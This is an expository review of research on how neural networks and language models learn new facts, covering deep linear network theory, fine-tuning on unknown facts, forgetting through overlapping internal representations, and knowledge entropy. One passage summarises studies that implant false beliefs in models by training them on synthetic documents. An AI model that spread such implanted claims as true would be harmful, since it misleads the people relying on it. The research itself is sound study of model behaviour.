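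In this example, the dimensions correspond to the branches of the family tree. The first describes the average animal, giving a property a value of 1 if all four animals have it, 0.5 if two do, and 0.25 if only one does. The second does the same for plants. The third adjusts the average animal in one direction for birds and in the other for fish, and the fourth similarly separates flowers from trees. The last four distinguish the two members of each pair. Together, the eight dimensions reproduce the original table exactly.

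The strongest dimension has a singular value of about 4.56. Broad distinctions tend to be strong because they involve many items and many properties. The dimensions that separate the two trees or the two flowers are weak because each member of a pair has only one property that the other lacks.

Some groups share too little structure for a network to learn them at all. Saxe and colleagues analysed categories hidden in noisy data and found that learning depends on a single quantity, which they call coherence:

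*C* = SNR × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

The data contain *N*ₒ items and *N*_f properties, of which *K*ₒ items and *K*_f properties belong to the category. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more often the category's properties occur within the category than properties occur in the background. If the category's coherence, *C*, is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it, while a category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of about 0.71, which is too low for the network to learn it.

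### How fast a dimension grows

When a deep linear network starts with very small random weights, it learns each dimension separately. The strength of a dimension in the network after training time *t* is

*a*(*t*) = *s*·e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) + *s*/*a*(0) − 1)

Here *s* is the dimension's full strength in the data, *a*(0) is its strength in the network at the start, and e is the constant 2.718…. The time *t* is in epochs, and the time constant τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. In the version by Saxe and colleagues, τ = 1/(*P*λ), where *P* is the number of training examples and λ is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles all the learning times without changing their ratios.

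The formula implies a growth rate of 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ, where *a* is how much the network has already learned and *s* − *a* is how much it still has to learn. Growth is therefore slow when the network has learned almost nothing, and it slows again as the dimension nears full strength.

The second effect exists because the network has two layers of connections. A dimension's strength is the product of an input weight and an output weight. The signal that changes the input weight passes through the output weight, and the signal that changes the output weight depends on activity that comes through the input weight. Both weights therefore change slowly while they are tiny and faster as they grow, so the dimension's strength follows an S-shaped curve with a long flat start.

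Solving the formula for the time at which a dimension reaches 95% of its full strength gives

*t* = (τ/2*s*) × ln[19(*s*/*a*(0) − 1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Some examples show how much the starting point and the strength each contribute:

| Dimension | Full strength *s* | Strength at the start *a*(0) | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and weak | 1 | 0.001 | 4.93τ |
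| Weak, already 80% known | 1 | 0.8 | 0.78τ |
| New and strong | 4.56 | 0.001 | 1.25τ |
| Strong, already 80% known | 4.56 | 3.65 | 0.17τ |

A new dimension with a strength of 1 takes about six times as long to learn as one of the same strength that is already 80% known. It takes 1.98τ to reach 5%, and at the start it grows about 160 times more slowly than the one that is 80% known. Stronger dimensions are also learned faster, and the two advantages multiply, so the strong, mostly known dimension is learned about 29 times faster than the weak new one.

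Prior learning saves much less time in a network without a middle layer. Such a network takes about 3.0τ to reach 95% of any dimension, weak or strong, when it starts from almost nothing, and about 1.4τ when it has already learned 80%. Starting at 80% therefore saves about half the time, compared with 84% in the deep network.

Because strong dimensions grow first, a deep network learns to tell animals from plants before birds from fish, and individual species from one another last. Children also learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes this order as a link between deep learning theory and child development.

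It also leads to temporary errors. In one example by Saxe and colleagues, the network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. While it has learned what animals have in common but not yet how birds differ from fish, its prediction that the salmon can fly rises, even though no training example included a flying salmon. The prediction falls again once the network learns how birds differ from fish. This happens because the quickest way to reduce the total error over all items makes a few answers worse for a time. Saxe and colleagues proved that this never happens in a network without a middle layer.

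### A bird that only partly fits

The sparrowhawk, the new bird in the 2020 paper, is more like the things people actually learn about than the simulated trout was. It has all the properties that animals share and all those that birds share. But it is small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk, a combination neither known bird has, and it has an identifying property of its own.

The new nine-row table shows how much of the information about the sparrowhawk is new. The animal and bird–fish dimensions change slightly and become a little stronger, because they now include another bird. Most other dimensions stay the same. The network needs one additional dimension to tell all three birds apart.

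McClelland and colleagues first trained the network on the sparrowhawk alone. The squared error on its properties fell almost immediately from 9 to about 2.5. At a moderate learning rate, this drop would take only a few presentations. At that point, the network's output for the sparrowhawk was the average of the sparrow's and the hawk's properties.

The remaining 2.5 is exactly the error this average should produce. The network gives 0.5 to "small", "meek", "large" and "fierce", when each should be 0 or 1, so their squared errors add up to 1. It also half-activates the identifying properties of the sparrow and the hawk, which adds 0.5, and does not activate the sparrowhawk's own identifying property at all, which adds 1.

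The researchers repeated the training with the connections into the output units frozen at first. The network's output for the new item still quickly came to match the average bird, and its answers about the other eight items did not change. As with the trout, changing the new item's own input connections was enough to learn the part that fitted.

The rest required changes to the shared connections. When the researchers allowed these changes and kept training on the sparrowhawk alone, the network learned it fully but lost much of what it had learned about the other two birds. It lost less about the fish and nothing about the four plants, which share no properties with the sparrowhawk. This suggested that replay could concentrate on items similar to the new one.

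With all nine items mixed together, the error on the sparrowhawk fell quickly to about 1, while the network made slightly more errors on the other birds. Adjusting its existing dimensions had produced a compromise. The new dimension hardly grew until about 1.5 units of time (epochs multiplied by the learning rate) had passed, and the network fully learned the sparrowhawk only during the third unit. Its performance on the other birds then recovered.

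The new dimension took as long to grow as it would have if the network had learned all nine items from scratch. Its measured curve almost exactly matched the one the formula predicts for an untrained network. Prior training on eight other living things made the familiar part of the sparrowhawk very easy to learn but did not speed up learning of the unfamiliar part.

Whether a new fact fits a schema is partly a matter of degree, and a learner can pick up different parts of the same fact at different speeds. If training stops early, the network has learned what the new bird shares with typical birds but not its own details. The rats may have faced only the easy part of the problem, so McClelland and colleagues suggest testing them on wells in places less like the ones they already know. Learning those locations might require slow, interleaved training.

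### When a new fact reverses an old one

The sparrowhawk contradicts nothing the network has learned about other animals. When a new fact does conflict with what the network has learned, prior knowledge can slow learning down. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, extended the theory to networks that start with the weights from an earlier task. One of their examples swaps the properties of two fish. A network has to make the same kind of change when a teacher corrects two swapped labels.

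In the exact mathematics, a deep linear network never learns the correction. A simplified case with two weights, one on the input side and one on the output side, shows why. Both start at 1, and their product is the strength of the old distinction. Reversing the distinction means changing the product from 1 to −1, so one weight would have to become negative while the other stayed positive. But both receive the same updates, so they shrink together, and the learning signal to each disappears as they approach zero.

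In a real simulation, small random differences eventually push the network away from this point and it learns the new arrangement, but it slows down badly on the way. A network without a middle layer does not have this problem, so the middle layer that speeds up learning along a known dimension also makes that dimension hard to reverse.

Braun and colleagues also kept the eight living things and taught the network an entirely new set of properties, which formed a colour hierarchy with the same kind of branching structure. The earlier training gave the network no advantage over starting from random weights of a similar size. The trout had benefited from existing links between internal patterns and properties, but those links did not help with the new properties.

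In this theory, training only on a new task eventually overwrites the old one completely. How much the network forgets depends only on how similar the two tasks are, so Braun and colleagues could calculate it before training began. Networks with non-linear units typically forgot more than the linear ones, and the calculation no longer predicted how much they would forget.

### From eight animals to a language model

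The evidence for this explanation comes from networks that had learned only eight items. The properties of those items formed a simple tree, while real knowledge also has distinctions that cut across such a tree, such as the one between male and female. The sparrowhawk network had two layers of connections and 32 hidden units. Saxe and colleagues list several abilities that a linear network cannot have, including working out causes and adapting to context.

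The formula also assumes that the initial weights are small and that the dimensions the network already has line up with those in the new data. Braun and colleagues point out that most real cases violate the second condition. Adding the sparrowhawk, for example, slightly changes two known dimensions as well as strengthening them. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) analyse such changes separately in *Supplementary Materials Sections 1 and 2*. The calculation for dimensions that are 80% known is therefore only a guide to how a network learns such an item. With other starting weights, networks can also enter a "lazy" regime, in which internal representations stay static (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024, *From Lazy to Rich*).

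Still, more than one kind of network learns fitting facts faster. The Rumelhart network, which is non-linear, learned fitting facts quickly and others slowly. McClelland and colleagues also tested a linear network that learns to reproduce its own input, without separate labels. In that network, the time needed to learn a dimension is inversely proportional to the square of its strength, so a dimension five times as strong takes one twenty-fifth of the time. The network again learned one part of the sparrowhawk example quickly and another part slowly. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) cites the 2020 work as evidence that deep networks learn about novel entities more slowly.

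The assumption that matters most for language models is that each item has its own input unit. The mathematics also works if each item is a pattern across many units, as long as the patterns for different items do not overlap. If they overlap, learning about one item also changes the answers about others, for better or worse, as in the 1995 account. McClelland noted in 2013 that the trout simulation would work with patterns instead of single units only if the new pattern had little in common with the existing ones.

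"Bergadena is in Greece" looks like a trout fact because it connects a new name to a country the model has already learned about. Under the theory, a model should learn it quickly and with little damage, provided the new name has connections of its own. Random codes, which caused almost no harm, may nearly meet that condition. A name that resembles those of real cities probably does not meet it, because a model would process the name partly through connections it also uses for Milan.

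## How language models take up new facts in fine-tuning

McClelland and colleagues chose every example their small networks trained on, so they knew which facts were new. Nobody has a list of which facts are new to a language model, so to test whether it learns unfamiliar facts more slowly, researchers first have to find out which facts it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used it to test whether training a model on facts it does not know encourages it to make things up, as John Schulman and others had suspected.

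### Measuring what a model knows

The method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), counts an answer as known if the model gives it when asked. Asking once is not enough, because the answer can change with the prompt and with chance. Gekhman and colleagues therefore put each question into ten few-shot prompts, each of which began with four random questions of the same kind and their answers. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the likeliest next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks partly at random. The resulting 170 answers put each fact into one of four categories:

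| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? The model always answers Ernest Holmes, which is right. |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? The greedy answers include Punta Gorda, which is right, and Belmopan. |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? The greedy answers include film director and actor, but some samples give journalist, which is right. |
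| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? The answers include Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, but never Hubbard County. |

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions made from entries in the public database Wikidata. For the model in this study, 36% of the facts were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown.

The method seems to work. The researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong for not exactly matching the expected text, and 90 were in fact wrong. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so it can have known few of those answers beforehand.

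But SLiCK measures familiarity, meaning how reliably the model already gives one particular answer, rather than how well a fact fits with everything else the model has learned. Benedict's location is classed as Unknown, for example, even though it is a very ordinary fact. The model's wrong answers were all American states, so it had already learned roughly what sort of place Benedict is, and "Hubbard County" would fit easily with that.

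SLiCK's Unknown category also mixes novel facts with conflicting ones, because SLiCK only counts correct answers. If the model's answers vary widely, as they do for Benedict, the true answer is new to the model and doesn't replace any particular existing answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the true answer contradicts one the model has already learned.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which are certain to be new, but a false birthplace for Barack Obama would replace a fact the model probably learned in pretraining. Inventing the person as well would avoid this. However, most new facts that a model is given in practice concern subjects that already appeared in its pretraining data. The researchers therefore chose real facts and had to accept a category that contains more than one kind of novelty.

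### Slow learning and rising errors

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on training sets of 6,142 questions each, and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They trained for 50 epochs, by which point the model answered every training question correctly.

No person, place or answer in the training set appeared in the test set, so training could not supply the test answers. If one fine-tuned model did worse than another, it was mostly failing on questions the original model could answer. The researchers used this drop in accuracy to measure hallucination.

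The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as the model learned the rest of the Unknown examples.

To test whether the Unknown facts were harmful or merely took the place of more useful examples, the researchers removed them and trained on the remaining data. This made almost no difference with early stopping, which ends training when performance on the development set peaks. After 50 epochs, however, models trained with the Unknown facts did clearly worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. The harm came from learning these facts, which had little effect until the models had learned them.

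A linear formula described the pattern well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* and *U* are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percent. By this formula, learning all the Unknown facts in a set that is half Unknown should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for that set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but it pools results from every epoch, and *U* rises as training goes on, so the deletion experiment is better evidence that the Unknown facts cause the harm.

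The damage also spread to seven kinds of question that were not in the training. For example, teaching the model where obscure places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder. The damage was smaller on these questions, at up to 6 points compared with 14.

The researchers then trained separate models on one category at a time:

| Training facts | Test accuracy at early stopping | Test accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts after 50 epochs |
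|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the best-known facts to be the safest choice. The advantage came mostly from test questions about other MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Training on partly learned facts seems to help a model retrieve others like them. WeaklyKnown facts did harm even though the model had some trace of them beforehand, so the risk rises gradually as familiarity falls.

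In a final test, the researchers kept the Unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. This suggests that learning the new answers caused the harm, and that merely training on the questions was fairly safe. However, the model declined to answer more than 40% of the test questions and got fewer right overall.

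Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but Kaplan and colleagues later reproduced the pattern on three others. They asked each question with 20 different prompts and trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the model was trained only on HighlyKnown facts. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with the Unknown facts than without them.

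Half-remembered facts were more easily lost, and accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell by 18 to 19 points in the two larger models. Training only on HighlyKnown facts also reduced the smallest model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to 4 or 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that such training favours easy retrieval and makes weaker knowledge harder to retrieve.

### Learning about invented people

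Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch because a pretrained model's training history is too large to reconstruct. The model had 44 million weights and learned from biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current home. The researchers tested its knowledge of each person with sentences it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by memorising the wording.

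Learning went through three phases. The model very quickly learned which values were common, such as which cities appear as birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. It began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model's attention layers were learning to carry information from a person's name to the point in the text where the model had to predict the answer. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a model that had already passed it. Without such patterns, the error signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name. A similar problem occurred in McClelland's trained network when the connections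 at both ends were random.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data much more often than others, although the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. The researchers got better results by training the model on a small group first and adding everyone else later.

As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it became overconfident about 16,000 test people who had never appeared in training. Ideally, it would have given each city or employer a probability that matched how common it was. Instead it assigned high probabilities to wrong answers, and so did worse than a model with no information about any individual. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had learned about, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers were reliable.

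Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people only. Within the first few hundred updates, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The researchers attribute the slow start partly to overconfidence, because the model must undo its confident wrong guesses before learning the right answers.

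Further training did no such damage when the model had already seen the people. In another run, it had seen most of a population only rarely and got about half of their attributes right. Fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70% without the sudden drop. Like the runs that Kaplan and colleagues did without Unknown facts, this result suggests that the new facts caused the damage. The researchers traced most of the damage to the feed-forward layers.

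The timing of the harm differed between the two experiments, however. In PaLM 2-S, it appeared as the model learned the Unknown facts, while the small model lost old knowledge before it had learned much that was new. Both studies used batches of 128 examples, so Gekhman's early stopping point corresponds to roughly 240 to 480 updates. Early stopping would have been little help to the small model, since about as many updates were enough to ruin it. Yet even the PaLM model trained entirely on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly after early stopping. The difference may come from the size of the models, the breadth of their pretraining or the learning rate, which was three times higher in the small model's fine-tuning.

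### Unfamiliar facts and unfitting facts

O'Neill and colleagues treat it as established that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts they already contain. The evidence for this is good, but it does not confirm the theory of schema consistency, which is about how well new facts fit existing knowledge. The trout and the penguin were both new to McClelland's network and differed in how well they fitted what it had already learned. In Gekhman's experiment, the model already contained the facts it learned quickly, so it mostly had to learn to produce them in the right format.

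The invented biographies show that a model can be slow to learn a fact even when it fits perfectly with what the model already knows. Every new person had the same six attributes as the old ones, with values drawn from the same pools. The model already knew that people are born in cities and work for companies, but it still had to learn which city went with which name. Like the sparrowhawk's own details, that link was arbitrary, so knowing about other people couldn't help. The results are compatible with the theory, but they test only its prediction of slow learning.

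Familiarity can speed up learning even when there is almost no schema to help. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifier codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Knowing about a disorder barely helps in guessing its code. They counted a code as latent knowledge if the model produced it at least once in 50 random samples.

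The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code if it had latent knowledge of it, and 11.4 epochs if it did not. It learned faster when the latent knowledge was stronger. After 20 epochs, it had learned 98.4% of the codes for which it had some latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others.

Partly known dimensions have a similar head start in deep linear networks. But a familiar code's head start comes from earlier exposure to the same code, whereas schema theory is about how knowledge of other things helps learning, as knowledge of the salmon and the sunfish helped with learning about the trout.

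Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of such help in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* They continued the pretraining of several small models, including GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, on short biographical facts. Some of these facts added new information, such as a relation, to something a model already knew, while others were completely new. Throughout training, the models did better on the related facts than on the completely new ones, as measured by how often the first word of the right answer was among a model's ten most likely next words.

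A schema account predicts this result, but it is not the only explanation. The models had already learned about the subjects of the related facts, so they may have processed those names more easily. A model can know a name well and still have no basis for guessing a new fact about the thing it names. The result shows that prior knowledge of the subject helps, but not how much more it helps when the new fact fits that knowledge.

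Other researchers have varied plausibility, which is closer to how well a fact fits what the model already knows, but they measured how firmly a model holds a fact, not how quickly it learns one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of a range of false claims, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The most plausible claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Others were false versions of events the model could have read about, or technical claims that sound right but are false. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

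After the same amount of training, the model generally kept defending the more plausible claims when another model argued against them, and used them in related tasks. The extreme claims were more brittle. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports that the most extreme claims were hard to implant in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It suggests that more capable models may resist more strongly because they have firmer prior beliefs.

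These experiments suggest that fit matters for language models, but most of the claims conflict with something the model has already learned, so the effects of poor fit and contradiction are hard to separate. A cleaner test would use facts that are all equally unknown, contradict nothing the model has learned, and differ only in how well the model's other knowledge prepares it to learn them. None of these studies includes such a test, so the finding that models learn new facts slowly should not yet be taken to mean that poor fit slows learning.

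### Models late in pretraining

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model takes in new facts less easily the longer its pretraining has gone on, the reverse of what we would expect if prior knowledge helps with learning. They used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during pretraining. They continued training these copies on biomedical abstracts and inserted 130 paragraphs about fictional but realistic subjects, ten times each.

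Copies of the model saved late in pretraining learned less about the fictional subjects than earlier copies did, and their scores on six standard tests of science knowledge and common sense fell more. Very early copies learned well but were weak models overall. Copies from about halfway through pretraining gave the best final results.

To explain this, the researchers looked at the values in the feed-forward layers' key-value memories, which they call memory vectors. For each input, a layer activates some vectors strongly and others weakly, then adds them up. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a model uses them:

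*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of a layer's average activity that goes to vector *i*, and the model's total entropy is the sum over all layers. A layer that used four vectors equally would have an entropy of 1.39. If one vector accounted for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, the entropy would be 0.17.

Entropy fell steadily during pretraining. Across saved copies of the model, it correlated at 0.94 with the amount learned and −0.96 with the amount forgotten. Kim and colleagues propose that a model late in pretraining relies on a small set of vectors, so new facts keep overwriting the ones it uses most.

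Correlations this high could still mislead, because many other things also change during pretraining. The researchers therefore took the final copy of OLMo and scaled up the weights that activate the less active half of the vectors. The model then learned more and forgot less. When they instead damped those vectors further, both learning and retention got worse. This supports the explanation, but only as a partial one, because the altered model still did not match an earlier copy with similar entropy, and the same treatment tended to harm models from earlier in pretraining.

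Zucchet and colleagues saw a different trend when they trained their small model on one group of invented people after another. The model learned later groups more easily, until the falling learning rate slowed all learning. The new people had exactly the same attributes as the old ones, so the attention patterns the model had built to recall one group also worked for the next. The biomedical text and fictional subjects in Kim's experiment offered less scope for such reuse, which may explain why long pretraining hurt there but helped in Zucchet's experiment. In both studies, models lost more old knowledge when they learned something new later in training.

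## Why new facts overwrite old ones

If a model processes the name Bergadena through connections it also uses for Milan, teaching it where Bergadena is could change its answer about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation against two others. The three explanations predict that different new facts will do harm.

### Habit, capacity or interference

One possibility is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Training rewards it for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering, so it may begin to guess even about facts it used to know. If so, training on unknown facts should do about the same harm whatever their subjects are called.

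Another possibility is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts, so new ones displace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old ones fairly evenly. The third explanation is interference. The model represents similar subjects with similar internal patterns, so changing its response to one also changes its response to the others. In that case, new facts should mainly damage knowledge of subjects that resemble those in the new facts.

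Kaplan and colleagues asked only what country a place is in, and varied only the names of the new places. To make realistic names, they cut real place names into tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads, and recombined them, turning Bergamo and Pasadena into Bergadena, for example. The other places had random codes for names, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers assigned each place a real country at random, with all countries appearing about equally often. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on between 1,000 and a million of these facts.

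The model learned all the new facts in every run. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points. With random codes, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every size.

A general habit of guessing doesn't easily explain this, because training on the codes rewarded guessing as much as training on the names did. Limited storage capacity is also an unlikely explanation, since a million codes need at least as much storage as a million names. With about 200 possible countries, a million answers contain less than 8 million bits of information, which is little for a model of this size, although the model must also tell the places apart.

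A narrower habit could still fit the results. The model might learn to guess only when a name looks like a town's, so it would guess about Milan but not about things with other kinds of names. But that habit would spread between similar names, so it would be hard to distinguish from interference.

The researchers also varied the answers, using real countries, invented countries with realistic names, or random codes. With a million facts, scores dropped 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like labels, whatever the kind of answer, and about 4 points when the places had codes.

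### More overlap, more forgetting

Names and codes differ in many ways, so Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like place name with tokens from codes. They then measured key overlap, the similarity between the model's internal patterns for two subjects, as the cosine of the angle between the patterns. The cosine is 1 when the patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that a pattern belonged to a city. Its average estimate for real cities was 0.91.

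| Names of the new places | Average overlap with real cities | Probability of being a city | Accuracy lost on real places, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The losses are for 10,000 new facts of each kind. The researchers measured the overlap before fine-tuning, so the new facts did not create it. A developer could in principle use the same measurement to compare the risks of two training sets before training on either. Bergadena shares pieces of words with real place names, which was enough to give it a similar internal pattern. It has no meaning in common with Milan, although Kaplan and colleagues call the name-like places "semantic".

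The researchers also tracked how far the model's patterns for real places moved during training, in a layer halfway through the network. In every run, these patterns shifted by about 5% in the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. The shift stayed near 5% when the model learned codes but reached about 11% when it learned name-like places. Teaching the name-like places with self-distillation, which greatly reduced forgetting, kept the shift near 5%.

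With name-like places, the similarities among real places changed more than they did under self-distillation, so the real places did not all shift together. They also became less similar to the invented places, so the model probably did not forget Milan by treating it as the same place as Bergadena. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model formed separate clusters for the new places, which displaced nearby real ones.

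### How a new fact changes an old answer

To explain why overlap should cause forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues use an associative memory, a simple mathematical model that stores all its facts in one table of numbers. Each subject has a key *k*, a list of numbers that stands for the model's internal pattern for it. Each answer has its own list of numbers, *u*. Multiplying an answer by a key gives a table, and the memory *W* is the sum of these tables:

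*W* = *u*(Italy)*k*(Milan)ᵀ + *u*(Greece)*k*(Athens)ᵀ + …

To look up a subject, the model multiplies *W* by its key and compares the result with each possible answer. The score of an answer is

*s* = *u*(answer)ᵀ *W* *k*(subject)

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If no two keys overlapped, looking up Milan would return only what the memory holds about Milan. Because real keys do overlap, each lookup also returns some of what the memory holds about similar subjects.

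Fine-tuning writes to the same table. To a good approximation, one training step on a new fact adds

Δ*W* = η(*u*(new answer) − *ū*)*k*(new subject)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and *ū* is the average of all the answers, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each one. The step moves the model towards the right answer and away from what it would otherwise have said. It also changes the score of every answer for every old subject, by

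η × *u*(answer)ᵀ(*u*(new answer) − *ū*) × *k*(new subject)ᵀ*k*(old subject)

The middle part depends only on the answers. The last part is the overlap between the keys, which equals their cosine if each key has length 1. A new fact therefore disturbs an old one in proportion to how much their subjects' keys overlap.

This example uses invented numbers to show how teaching a model "Bergadena is in Greece" can damage "Milan is in Italy". The numbers are only illustrative, because the theory predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many a model will lose. Suppose the memory starts with only the fact about Milan, so Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.8, while a random code's overlap with Milan is 0.1. Italy and Greece do not overlap as answers. Suppose also that teaching the model that a place is in Greece raises that place's score for Greece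 by 0.5 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.5.

Before training, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy simply because it resembles Milan. After one step, it scores 0.5 for Greece and 0.3 for Italy, so the model has learned the new fact. Milan's scores shift by 0.8 times as much:

| Training | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bergadena in Greece | 0.6 | 0.4 |
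| Bergadena and a second, equally similar town in Greece | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two random codes in Greece | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After learning about Bergadena, the model is still right about Milan but less certain. After learning about the second town, it places Milan in Greece. Learning the two codes barely changes anything.

In the experiment, the new places were in many different countries, so they pushed the answer for Milan in many directions. These pushes partly cancel out, but like the steps of a random walk they tend to leave a net shift, which grows as more facts arrive. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the chance of forgetting an old fact falls as the following quantity rises:

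*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*))

Here *m* is the margin by which the right answer originally beat the next best one, and *d* is the length of the keys. *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. More new facts, more overlap and a higher learning rate all make forgetting more likely, while a larger margin protects a fact. This agrees with the finding that models lost half-known facts more readily than well-known ones. The theory also explains why forgetting levels off once a model has learned the new facts, since little error is left to correct.

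But the formula does not match the results when the number of facts and the overlap change together. If the measured cosines are the right overlaps, *S* is at least 200,000 for a million random codes and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The codes should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, while the names caused a drop of about 10. The overlap that all the names and codes share with real cities may matter less than the formula implies. Because the countries appeared equally often, pushes along that shared part could have mostly cancelled out.

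The derivation also makes two assumptions that did not hold in the experiment. It assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but thousands of the invented places shared a country. Kaplan and colleagues argue that repeated answers change the size of the effect but not the ranking of the risks. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the patterns for real places moved by 11%. The theory is most useful for explaining why subjects with greater overlap are harmed more by the same number of new facts.

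### Less attention to the subject

The associative memory explanation depends on the right key reaching the store. But Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that learning unknown facts can also weaken a model's attention to the subject of a question.

Researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university. They first taught a Qwen model about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining on biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing. In four further versions of the fine-tuning data, they replaced the questions about one attribute, such as university, with questions about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

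The model's accuracy on the attribute with unknown facts more than halved. For universities, it fell from 44.2% to 17.9%, even though the test asked only about people the model had learned about in pretraining. Accuracy on the other attributes changed by at most about 3 points. Accuracy on a separate set of questions about real facts fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

A few unknown facts could do severe damage if the training data contained no known facts about the same attribute. When the researchers kept some known examples, accuracy declined gradually until the unknown ones dominated. The damage from new facts therefore depends partly on the other facts in the training data.

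Dang and colleagues measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it began its answer. The more unknown facts there were about an attribute, the less the model attended to the name and the more mistakes it made. A model that attends less to the name relies more on the rest of the question, which is nearly the same for everyone.

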